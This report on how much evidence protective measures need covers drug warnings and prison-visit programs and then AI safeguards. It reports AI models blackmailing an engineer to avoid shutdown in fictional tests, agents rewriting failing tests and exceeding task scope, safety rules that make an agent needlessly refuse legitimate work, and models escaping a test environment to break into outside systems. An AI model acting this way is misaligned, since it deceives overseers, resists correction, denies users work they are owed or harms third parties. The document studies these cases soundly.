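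The estimated effect of the antidepressant warning depends heavily on whether the earlier decline in youth suicide would have continued without it. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 19 fell from 6.4 per 100,000 in 1990 to 4.2 in 2002, or by about 0.18 a year. In 2005 it was 4.4. If the decline would have continued, the 2005 rate should have been about 3.7, and there were roughly 300 extra deaths that year among some 43 million young people. If the decline would have stopped in 2002 anyway, there were fewer than 100 extra deaths. We can't determine from the earlier data which assumption is right.

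Khan, Arora and Prasad (2026), in *A Tragic Unintended Consequence*, cite 2,365 excess deaths among children and 3,593 among young adults from 2005 to 2010. These figures assume that the earlier decline would have continued. Soumerai and colleagues acknowledge that other events might have contributed to the rise in suicides. According to Patient Care Online (2024), they considered the opioid epidemic, social media and the 2008 recession, and remained confident in their findings.

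### The defense of the warning

Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, all former FDA officials, replied to Khan and colleagues. Two of them had contributed research while the agency was deciding on the warning. They argue that the timing is wrong. From 2004 to 2007, antidepressant prescriptions for the young fell by 20%, and youth suicides fell too. Prescriptions had returned to their 2004 level by 2011, and suicide among girls began its steepest rise only after that. This table gives suicide rates as multiples of the 2004 rate, using federal data from Stone and colleagues.

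| Group | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 10–14 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Girls 15–19 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Boys 10–14 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 2.17 | 1.41 |
| Boys 15–19 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Women 55–59 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
| Men 55–59 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

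The fall after 2004 is less impressive than it looks, at least for girls, because the rate was unusually high in 2004. Among girls aged 10 to 14, it fell by 46% from 2004 to 2007, but by only about 5% from 2003 to 2007. The jump in 2004 might be an effect of the first public advisory, in October 2003, if that was enough to frighten doctors and parents. But it came too early to be an effect of the boxed warning itself, and Spielmans and colleagues make this objection to an influential 2007 study that linked the two.

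The later years are harder for Khan and colleagues to explain. Antidepressant prescriptions for 12- to 17-year-olds rose by 43% between 2016 and 2022, so the warning can hardly have kept suicide rates high by reducing prescriptions. Prescription trends were also similar for boys and girls, but suicide rates dropped by about 30% from their peak only among boys. These facts make it implausible that the warning explains most of the rise in suicide in the 2010s, though they don't rule out a smaller effect in the years when treatment fell.

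Khan and colleagues compared young people with people aged 55 and over, whom the warning didn't target. Suicide rates rose much less in the older group. Stone and colleagues reply that rates rose by 25–44% between 2001 and 2021 among men aged 55–64 and women aged 55–74. Older adults are a poor comparison group in any case, because some studies in the 2024 review found that their treatment for depression also declined after the warnings.

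The warning may not have caused the fall in prescriptions. BBC documentaries, news coverage and lawsuits had already made people nervous about the drugs. Several popular brands lost patent protection, and manufacturers cut promotional spending by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. Prescriptions fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54, which Stone and colleagues think fits a drop in marketing better than a warning about children.

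The last step in the argument is that less treatment leads to more suicides, which Stone and colleagues also doubt. In trials, about 85% of people on antidepressants improved no more than they would have on a placebo, and about 70% of people who die by suicide had no contact with mental health services during their last year. That limits how many deaths the warning could have caused, though if it discouraged people from seeking care, some of those who had no contact might have died because of it. Dawson and Pies (2026), in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?*, conclude that the drugs seem to protect adults overall and don't increase completed suicides among the young. But Khan and colleagues' argument requires treatment to reduce suicides among the young, and a finding of no increase doesn't establish that.

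One study measured suicide attempts by counting poisonings with psychiatric drugs, but Spielmans and colleagues report that this measure misses about 60% of attempts. In US data, about a third of these poisonings weren't suicide attempts. The poisoning study also found that antidepressant use changed by less than one percentage point. For example, a fall in use from 2% of young people to 1.5% would be a 25% decline, but it would affect only one young person in 200.

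### Would removing the box settle it?

Khan and colleagues originally wrote that the FDA's advisers had acted on data that weren't statistically significant, but the combined results of the trials on children were significant. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, they point out that for several individual drugs the confidence interval included the possibility of no effect. Each drug had only a few trials, though, so an unclear result for one drug is weak evidence that it is safe. Their complaint about access to data is stronger. Khan says he asked Stone for the data behind Stone's analysis of the adult trials and Stone refused, so outsiders haven't been able to check it.

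Both sides also cite Europe, where suicide among 15- to 19-year-olds declined from 2011 to 2022. Stone and colleagues argue that European labels are stricter, since they advise against antidepressants for depression in anyone under 18, so Europe should have done worse if warnings caused suicides. Khan and colleagues answer that European labels list this advice among the ordinary precautions and let doctors use their judgment, and that prescriptions for young people increased in several countries. The decline fits both arguments, so it doesn't help much in choosing between them.

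Britain may provide a better test. Its medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced in October that antidepressant leaflets would get a boxed notice directing patients to information on suicidal thoughts. The MHRA's chief safety officer said the aim was "not to discourage use", roughly the FDA's intention too. If researchers track treatment, monitoring and suicide attempts starting before the change, they could learn whether the notice has the effect the regulator wants.

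In their reply, Khan and colleagues concede that it is hard to show the American warning caused suicides. They propose removing the boxed warning, moving its contents to the label's ordinary warnings and watching what happens. Lopez Bernal and colleagues list withdrawing a measure among the ways to strengthen a time-series study, because an effect that reverses when the measure ends is less likely to be a coincidence. But removing the box everywhere at once would again leave no comparison group. The current US health secretary has also publicly attacked these antidepressants, and those attacks could change prescribing at the same time.

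Stone and colleagues think removing the boxed warning would be dangerous because a doctor who doesn't suspect the drug may raise the dose when a young patient gets worse soon after starting an antidepressant. They also say there is no published evidence that doctors or lawyers take a warning less seriously when it isn't in a box. If the box makes no difference, moving the warning out of it might neither bring treatment rates back up nor cause the harm they fear.

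In 2016 the FDA removed a boxed warning about psychiatric side effects from bupropion, an antidepressant that people also take to quit smoking, after a large trial found no increase in serious problems. That precedent doesn't help much with the antidepressant warning for young people, because the trials confirm that the drugs can make some of them suicidal. The dispute is about how the warning affects treatment, which no trial has tested. Treatment for depression fell after the warnings, and there is no good evidence that monitoring improved. It is still unknown whether more young people died as a result.

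### Safety programs with missing data

If a drug's risks might outweigh its benefits, the FDA can go beyond warnings and require the manufacturer to develop a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). The program may include training doctors, registering patients or restricting who can sell the drug, and the manufacturer then has to report on how well it works.

Requiring reports on whether a safety program works is a good idea in principle, but the reports on the FDA's drug safety programs were often poor. In 2013 the US health department's inspector general reviewed reports on 49 programs in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies...*. Nearly half the reports lacked information that the FDA had requested, and ten were late. The FDA judged that seven of the 49 programs had met all their goals. But it had no reliable way to assess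 whether the programs were effective, so meeting every goal was weak evidence that a program had made patients safer.

The FDA could ask for specific evidence of effectiveness but couldn't require it. It also missed its own 60-day deadline for reviewing the reports in all but one case, which left manufacturers less time to fix a problem before their next report was due.

A second HHS OIG report, in 2020, examined programs meant to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. One program, for long-acting opioids, aimed mainly to reduce serious harm from inappropriate prescribing, misuse and abuse. The FDA couldn't tell whether it had reduced that harm, because there were no baseline data and federal and state governments were trying other ways to curb opioid misuse at the same time. Some manufacturers were also undermining their own programs with deceptive marketing.

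The FDA could tell that manufacturers kept missing their targets for training doctors. In 2018 it changed the program's goals so that it would measure how many doctors took voluntary training instead of trying to measure harm to patients. Training is much easier to count, but it is a surrogate endpoint, and a doctor can finish a course without prescribing any differently. The inspector general recommended making the training compulsory, but the FDA disagreed.

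### How the clozapine program ended

One of these programs, for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, did get a thorough review. Clozapine can help people when other drugs have failed. In a trial with 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide, died by suicide or went to the hospital over two years, compared with 32% of those on another drug, olanzapine. But clozapine can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Elimination of the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Clozapine* (2025) cites an FDA review of 13 studies in which this happened to about 1% of patients, up to 6% of whom died, or at most about six deaths for every 10,000 people who take the drug.

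Doctors can catch the problem early with blood tests. The program required a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that, or about 39 tests in the first year. Doctors and pharmacies had to enroll, and pharmacies had to check that the patient was enrolled and had test results on file before handing over the drug. A missing form could interrupt treatment. Psychiatric Times reported a survey in which 60% of clinicians who prescribed clozapine said the requirements had often delayed their patients' medicine. Patients who miss doses may have to build up to their full dose again, and some relapse and end up in the hospital.

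The FDA re-examined the program by asking whether the risk had changed since it approved clozapine in 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk better, and how often they tested patients' blood. It reviewed published research and reports of side effects. It also worked with a Boston hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs, and used Sentinel, its own system for analyzing medical records. The studies, which together covered 20 years, found that the risk remained and was greatest in the first few months of treatment, but that doctors knew much more about it than in 1989.

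In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the requirements to document and verify blood counts for clozapine were unnecessary. The dissenter, the psychiatrist Walter Dunn, would have kept a simpler program for the first 18 weeks, when patients are in the most danger. The agency announced in February 2025 that it would end the program, and the change took effect on June 13, according to the FDA (2025). It kept the drug's boxed warning, added a new guide for patients and still recommends the same blood tests, but pharmacies no longer have to see the results.

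None of this evidence measured the program's net benefit. The studies described the disease and how doctors managed it, but they had no comparable group of American patients outside the program. The FDA asked whether the program was still necessary to ensure that clozapine's benefits outweighed its risks, so a lack of evidence counted against the program. If critics had needed to prove that the program caused more deaths than it prevented, the FDA might well have kept it. The FDA can still check whether its decision was right, because it has years of records from before the change and an exact date on which the rules ended. If doctors now test less often and more patients die of infections, that would support Dunn's position.

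### Scared Straight

Scared Straight programs are a rare case in which researchers tested a protective measure with randomized trials. In the 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who were in trouble or at risk of it. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described prison life in brutal detail, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, followed 17 teenagers through a visit and reported that 16 stayed out of trouble for the next three months.

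The film didn't show how many of the young people would have stayed out of trouble without the visit, so we can't tell whether the visit accounts for the 94% who did. The criminologist James Finckenauer compared 46 young people who visited Rahway with 35 who didn't. Over six months, 41% of the visitors committed a new offense, compared with 11% of the others, which means 89% stayed out of trouble without a visit. In an earlier experiment in Michigan, in 1967, 43% of visitors and 17% of the others offended again.

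Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed nine American trials with 946 participants in *"Scared Straight" and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, and could combine the results of seven. The odds of a new offense were 1.68 times as high for young people who took part as for those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30% of a group would have offended without the program, about 42% would offend with it (interval 34% to 50%).

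The trials were small, the newest dates from 1992, and the assignment to groups in Finckenauer's study didn't go entirely to plan. The trials also don't explain why the visits backfired. But they are much better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of the antidepressant warning. When researchers decide by lottery who visits a prison, the two groups should be alike on average, and a recession or a change in policing will affect both, so nobody has to guess how a trend would have continued. The trials also measured new offenses directly, while some studies of the warning had to use poisonings in place of suicide attempts.

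### Baselines, comparison groups and the power to stop

Finckenauer could create a comparison group because the prison had room for only a limited number of visitors. The FDA's warning reached the whole country at once, as would a law requiring every chatbot to adopt a suicide protocol on the same day. An AI developer changing its own filter, however, can give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users.

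Baseline data matter more when a measure reaches everyone at once. Researchers had decades of suicide rates from death certificates issued before the antidepressant warning, but only one good study had data on monitoring, which the warning was supposed to improve. The opioid programs had no baseline for the harms they were meant to reduce. In both cases, someone could have started collecting the missing data before the measure began, which would have taken little effort compared with the twenty years of argument that followed.

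Good evidence also needs to reach someone who can act on it. A single agency ran the clozapine program and could end it within months of its advisers' vote, but sheriffs, schools and state legislatures can each set up prison visits themselves. In 2003, a year after Petrosino and colleagues published their first pooled results, Illinois passed a law requiring Chicago's public schools to take students at risk of committing crimes on tours of state prisons.

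## How much evidence a safeguard can be expected to supply

Randomized trials showed that prison visits made teenagers more likely to offend, while the effect of the antidepressant warning is still disputed after two decades of statistics. Developers of a new AI safeguard usually start with less evidence than exists for either of these measures, perhaps only a reason to think it will work. Better evidence takes more money and time to gather, and some kinds of evidence don't exist for the disasters people fear most.

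### Mechanisms and benchmarks

The easiest evidence to supply is a plausible mechanism, meaning an account of how the safeguard would reduce harm. For example, if a filter stops a model from explaining how to make a toxin, the toxin will be harder to make for people who need the explanation. A mechanism can show that a safeguard might work, but the heart drugs that killed patients had a plausible mechanism too. A mechanism doesn't show how large the effect is or whether something else cancels it out.

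A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases. It can show how often a filter catches known attacks and how often it blocks harmless requests, and it lets a developer compare two versions under the same conditions. But a benchmark score is a surrogate for real harm, and developers can raise the score without reducing the harm.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes a case of this at Anthropic. The company tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by acting unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three such tests. The researchers then trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, but the rate fell only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly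 three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

Training on cases like the test greatly improved the test score but didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. After Anthropic used such training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had the training. Kutasov and colleagues consider the method risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer.

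Another set of training data, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better. It produced the same improvement on the original test with 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 85 million, and the model trained on it also did best in an audit of misaligned behavior. Developers can likewise score other safeguards on tests that nobody used while building them. The audit is still a surrogate, though, because it is automated and doesn't measure harm to anyone.

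### What expert testers can find

Expert testers, often called red teams, try to defeat a safeguard as an attacker would, and can find weaknesses that no benchmark includes. Their results are less informative when they find nothing. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without discovering a general way around its safeguards. If discoveries come at a steady average rate, that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one about every 333 hours. A hundred attackers as skilled as the testers, working 100 hours each, might make anywhere from zero to 30 discoveries.

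The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, says its members test each safeguard alone and then test them together, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. In-house testers know the system well but may share its designers' blind spots, so companies also hire outside teams and pay bounties to people who report flaws. Many companies give testers more access than they expect attackers to have, so that any error makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. These methods are a good way to learn how strong a safeguard is, but developers need a different kind of test to learn how much it burdens legitimate users.

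### The same tasks with and without a safeguard

In a paired comparison, researchers run the same tasks with and without the safeguard. Dai and Wang (2026) did this in *AGENTGUARD* with an AI agent that writes software. Such agents sometimes change files unrelated to the task, or rewrite a failing test instead of fixing the bug. Dai and Wang turned 461 records of agents misbehaving into 15 rules. One rule is not to weaken a check after failing it, unless changing the check is part of the task. The agent reads only the rules relevant to its current job, and nothing forces it to obey them.

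Dai and Wang then gave 100 new tasks to an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Each task combined legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent did every task three times with the rules and three times without them, for 300 runs in each condition.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Did something abnormal, such as exceeding the task's scope | 69.0% | 26.7% |
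| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Three reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them. They counted 129 runs with safety gains, 32 with adverse effects and 139 with no effect. The 32 leaves out some of the harm, because in 29 of the runs with safety gains the agent also failed to do some of the legitimate work. In total, the rules caused lost work in 55 runs and made seven runs less safe.

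This is better evidence than most safeguards have, because it covers benefits and harms under the same conditions. The fall in abnormal behavior is too large to be due to chance, and the rules added only 2.5% to the cost of a run. The fall in completed work could be due to chance, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 3, so the true loss could also be serious.

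The study's main omission is ordinary work. Every task had a planted problem, and most real tasks presumably don't. Suppose one real task in 100 has such a problem, and the rules make the agent abandon legitimate work in 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 tasks, the 100 with a problem would produce about 43 safety gains and 18 runs with lost work at the study's rates. The other 9,900 would add 99 more runs with lost work. That would make nearly three runs with lost work for every safety gain, whereas the study found more than two safety gains for every run with lost work.

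The rules could still be worthwhile, since wiping a company's files is much worse than leaving a task unfinished. Dai and Wang didn't measure how much damage each abnormal action would do, so their results can't show whether the rules are worthwhile. All the tasks also involved the same software project, and the reviewers could see which runs had used the rules. The study had no third group that gave the agent only a short instruction to be careful, and such an instruction might have produced much of the gain. Nobody adapted their attacks to get around the rules, as real attackers would.

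### Rollouts and real outcomes

Developers can fill some of these gaps by studying real users. The Frontier Model Forum describes staged deployment, in which a company gives a powerful new model to a few partners or verified customers and widens access as it learns more. Because the early users differ from the public, comparing the two groups provides little evidence about a safeguard's effects. A company could instead give a new filter to randomly chosen customers each week until everyone had it, and compare those who had the filter with those still waiting.

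A randomized rollout can measure false refusals precisely. If a new filter cuts the rate from 1% to 0.5%, then 100,000 legitimate requests in each group will produce about 1,000 false refusals in one and 500 in the other. Rare misuse is harder to measure, because a difference between ten frauds and five could easily be luck. A fraudster blocked by the filter may also open a second account and end up in the group without it. That moves fraud from one group to the other, so the filter looks more effective than it is.

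The most direct evidence is a change in the harm itself, such as money lost to fraud or the number of computer break-ins. AI companies usually can't see these outcomes and would need data from banks, hospitals or the police. They would also need a comparison group, in case the banks improved their own security in the same month the safeguard was introduced.

### Disasters that have never happened

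With the worst harms, there may be no outcomes to observe. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and a safeguard halves it. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe is then about 95% with the safeguard and 90% without it, so a catastrophe-free decade is almost no evidence that the safeguard works.

Researchers can still study the steps that lead to the harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers and outside researchers estimate the remaining risk from how much effort testers need to defeat a safeguard and from expert estimates of how many attackers there are and how long they would persist. Suppose testers need 40 hours to get around a filter, and experts think 70 of 100 would-be attackers would give up within a day while the other 30 would keep going for months. The filter then stops about 70. But if somebody posts the method online and getting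 around the filter takes only ten minutes, it stops almost nobody. The estimates may be wrong, but the calculation shows that the developer should watch for published methods.

### Safety cases for safeguards

A safety case combines such evidence into an organized argument that a particular use of a system is safe enough (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). Companies in nuclear power and aviation already write them. Each one consists of an objective, an argument that the system meets it, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. In one sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the objective is less than a one-in-10-million chance per year that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

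If a model has dangerous abilities, much of its safety case will be about its safeguards. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published guidance on this part, *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems*. It recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan how to keep assessing them after release, and explain why the evidence and the plan are good enough.

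A safety case is about the remaining risk, not net benefit, so it gives developers no reason to avoid false refusals. They could correct for this by adding a second objective, such as a maximum rate of false refusals for working biologists, and giving separate evidence that they meet it.

There is also little evidence that safety cases themselves are effective, as Buhl and colleagues acknowledge. They note that critics think safety cases create false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Most practitioners believe safety cases are effective, but expert opinion is fairly weak evidence.

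### Measuring a six-week delay

There is even less evidence for Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement. The delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026).

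The next day, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research continues in the meantime.

A rule that applies to every new model can have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to study a ban on using each new AI model for internal research until a set number of days after its training. A 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126.

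The basis for these estimates is uncertain. The forecasting model calculates how much more computing power, or equivalent improvement in methods, developers need before AI can replace their programmers. It originally did this using the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say this method has "huge weaknesses" and prefer to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts earlier after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

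ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant of the model and changed one assumption, about how quickly AI improves at judging whether a promising test result will have real value. That moved the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029.

A model whose dates can move by 20 months can still be used to estimate a delay of two days, because the estimate is the difference between two forecasts, one with the delay and one without, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. Errors that affect the two forecasts differently will still bias the estimate. For example, if progress depends more on pretraining than the model assumes, the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by longer than two or three days.

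More importantly, the estimate only forecasts when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so it omits the delay's two main stated aims, which are to make Anthropic's next model better aligned and harder to steal. If better security prevents a theft, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later. The estimate also leaves out the delay's downsides. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, two or three days is very little by the standard of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which he had argued two months earlier for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

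Anthropic could supply better evidence. It could hire a team to try to steal its model weights before and after the delay, and it could publish what its staff did with the time. It would also need to show what it would have done without the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, the delay would have changed little.

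### Do some protections need no trial?

One objection to requiring evidence for safeguards is that some obviously work. Gordon Smith and Jill Pell made this point in a mock review of randomized trials of parachutes, published in the British Medical Journal in 2003. They found no such trials, and suggested that the most radical supporters of evidence-based medicine volunteer for a parachute trial.

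Parachutes don't need a trial because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies and almost everyone with one survives. The effect is immediate, engineers understand it, and nothing else could explain such a large difference. Few medical treatments are like that. In *Most Medical Practices Are Not Parachutes* (2018), Hayes and colleagues searched papers citing Smith and Pell and found 35 medical practices that somebody had compared to a parachute. Researchers had started or completed randomized trials of 22 of them, and the trials showed a clear benefit for only six. These results probably exaggerate how often doctors are wrong about what is obvious, because nobody needs to defend the most obvious treatments in print.

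A trial can also miss a real benefit. In another joke paper in 2018, Yeh and colleagues randomly gave volunteers a parachute or an empty backpack before they jumped from planes parked on the ground, and found that parachutes made no difference. A developer could miss a filter's benefit in the same way by testing it only on users who aren't attackers.

Some AI safeguards seem close to parachutes. For example, an agent that can't connect to the internet can't attack a website. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first escaped from a test environment, so developers should check that even an obvious protection works. Filters are much less like parachutes, because some blocked attackers succeed elsewhere and most blocked users may be harmless.

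### A standard that depends on the stakes

If heart drugs need a trial and parachutes don't, some AI safeguards should also need more proof than others. Under a graded standard, an intervention needs more proof the more it costs, the more people it affects and the harder it is to undo. It needs less proof the more severe or urgent the risk is.

This follows from the earlier rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake. An intervention should go ahead if its chance of doing more good than harm exceeds *A*/(*A* + *R*), where *A* is the loss from wrongly adopting it and *R* is the loss from wrongly rejecting it. *A* is larger when the intervention is expensive, far-reaching or hard to reverse, and *R* is larger when the harm it is meant to prevent is severe. Urgency matters because people go without protection while they wait for better evidence.

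| | Crisis-line link | Broad biology filter | Long halt to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A line of text | Blocked research and medical questions | Benefits of better models lost or delayed |
| Reach | Users who mention suicide | Everyone who asks about biology | Potentially everyone |
| Ease of undoing | Within a day | Days to months | Easy to end, but a lost lead may be permanent |
| Risk it addresses | Individual deaths | A pandemic | Loss of control over AI |
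| Evidence needed first | A plausible mechanism and a working number | Expert testing and a paired comparison | Forecasts under several assumptions, and a plan for using the time |

A good argument should be enough for a developer to add a crisis-line link. A trial would probably be a greater burden than the link could be, and users would go without the link while it ran.

A broad biology filter needs more evidence, because it can take away a tool that researchers rely on. Before launch, the developer should have experts attack the filter and run real biology questions with and without it to count the false refusals. The developer needn't prove that terrorists would otherwise have succeeded, since the possible harm is so great. But it should have to supply more evidence the longer the filter stays, because after six months it will have had time to build a narrower one and will have data on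 the people the filter blocked.

A long halt to training has high stakes on both sides. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years. No trial can settle this disagreement. Supporters of a halt can still be expected to say how they would detect cheating, what safety researchers would do with the time and what results would end the halt. They should also show that their case holds under reasonable changes to their forecasts.

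### Can the assessor choose the answer?

Critics can object that a graded standard lets assessors choose the answer. Suppose a mistaken halt to training would cost $10 trillion. If mistakenly failing to halt would cost $20 trillion, the halt needs better than a one-in-three chance of doing more good than harm. If failing to halt would cost $1,000 trillion, a 1% chance is enough. Nobody has measured either cost, so assessors can pick the figure that supports the decision they already wanted.

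Lifland accepts a similar problem with government decisions to block AI models. He thinks the state of the science makes contested judgment calls unavoidable, but he would still rather have the government make them than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. The same reasoning suggests that a developer shouldn't be the only one to grade its own safeguards.

Any standard of proof implies a judgment about how bad one kind of mistake is relative to the other. Demanding the same proof from every intervention would apply the same judgment to a crisis-line link and a halt to training. Sorting interventions into fixed categories would give assessors less freedom. The FDA assigns types of medical device to classes, so a company can't argue for an easier test by saying its own pacemaker is especially urgent. A regulator could similarly put short notices in one class and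 filters that cover a whole scientific field in another.

Assessors can also be required to use the same estimate of a risk in every decision. A developer that considers biological misuse dangerous enough to justify a filter on thin evidence should have to use that estimate when it decides whether to release the model. Exaggerating the danger to justify the filter would then make the release harder to defend.

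## Laws that require chatbot reminders and suicide protocols

By June 2026, eleven American states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Chatbot laws*), all of which require chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. A crisis-line link is so small a burden that a good argument may be enough to justify it. The laws also require chatbots to tell users, often repeatedly, that they aren't talking to a human. These reminders are a small burden too, but it is less clear that they do any good.

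### What the laws require

New York acted first, with *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York State Legislature, 2025), whose rules took effect on November 5, 2025. The law covers AI companions, meaning systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The company that provides the companion must tell users that they aren't communicating with a human. It must do so at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It also needs a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refers the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

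California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell adults that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. To run a companion chatbot, an operator must have a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a crisis referral for users who express such thoughts. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

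The other states mostly adapted these two models. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) sorts the laws by how often users must get a reminder.

| Minimum frequency of reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every hour for minors, every three hours for adults | Connecticut, Washington |

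Oregon's and Washington's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on July 1 of that year, according to WashU Law. Beyond reminders, the Washington State Legislature requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human, even when a user asks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*, Washington also restricts "excessive praise" of minors and includes eating disorders in its crisis protocol, while Oregon restricts rewards that keep minors chatting.

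A three-hour timer misses a lot of heavy use. Someone in New York who talks to a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night will see the opening notice each time but never a three-hour reminder. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that it is unclear whether a short pause restarts California's timer.

### The deaths that prompted the laws

California's bill was partly a response to the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, said he used it day and night and had told it he was considering suicide, according to StateScoop. Garcia sued Character.AI, and the parents of another teenager, named Raine, sued OpenAI. Fox-Sowell reports that both families allege the chatbots did not intervene when the boys expressed thoughts of self-harm.

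If the allegations are right, a suicide protocol directly targets what went wrong. Reminders are meant to reduce emotional dependence, which they can do only if people depend less on a companion when reminded that it is a machine.

### The case for and against reminders

Some people lose track of what they are talking to. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health*, Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, researchers at the nonprofit Data & Society, give the example of Thongbue Wongbandue, who left his home in New Jersey to meet a woman who was actually a chatbot. They argue that companies design these systems to keep people talking, and that frequent reminders should be one of several protections. The American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to build in regular reminders, according to The State News' *AI companion chatbots regulations are being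 reevaluated as they expand* (2026).

There is some evidence of the harm that reminders are supposed to reduce. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who seek emotional support from AI companions have lower well-being, but unhappy people may be more likely to seek that support. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play games for three weeks. They found no overall harm to people's social lives, but participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. This may be a reason to remind people that it isn't human, although the larger effects were not necessarily harmful.

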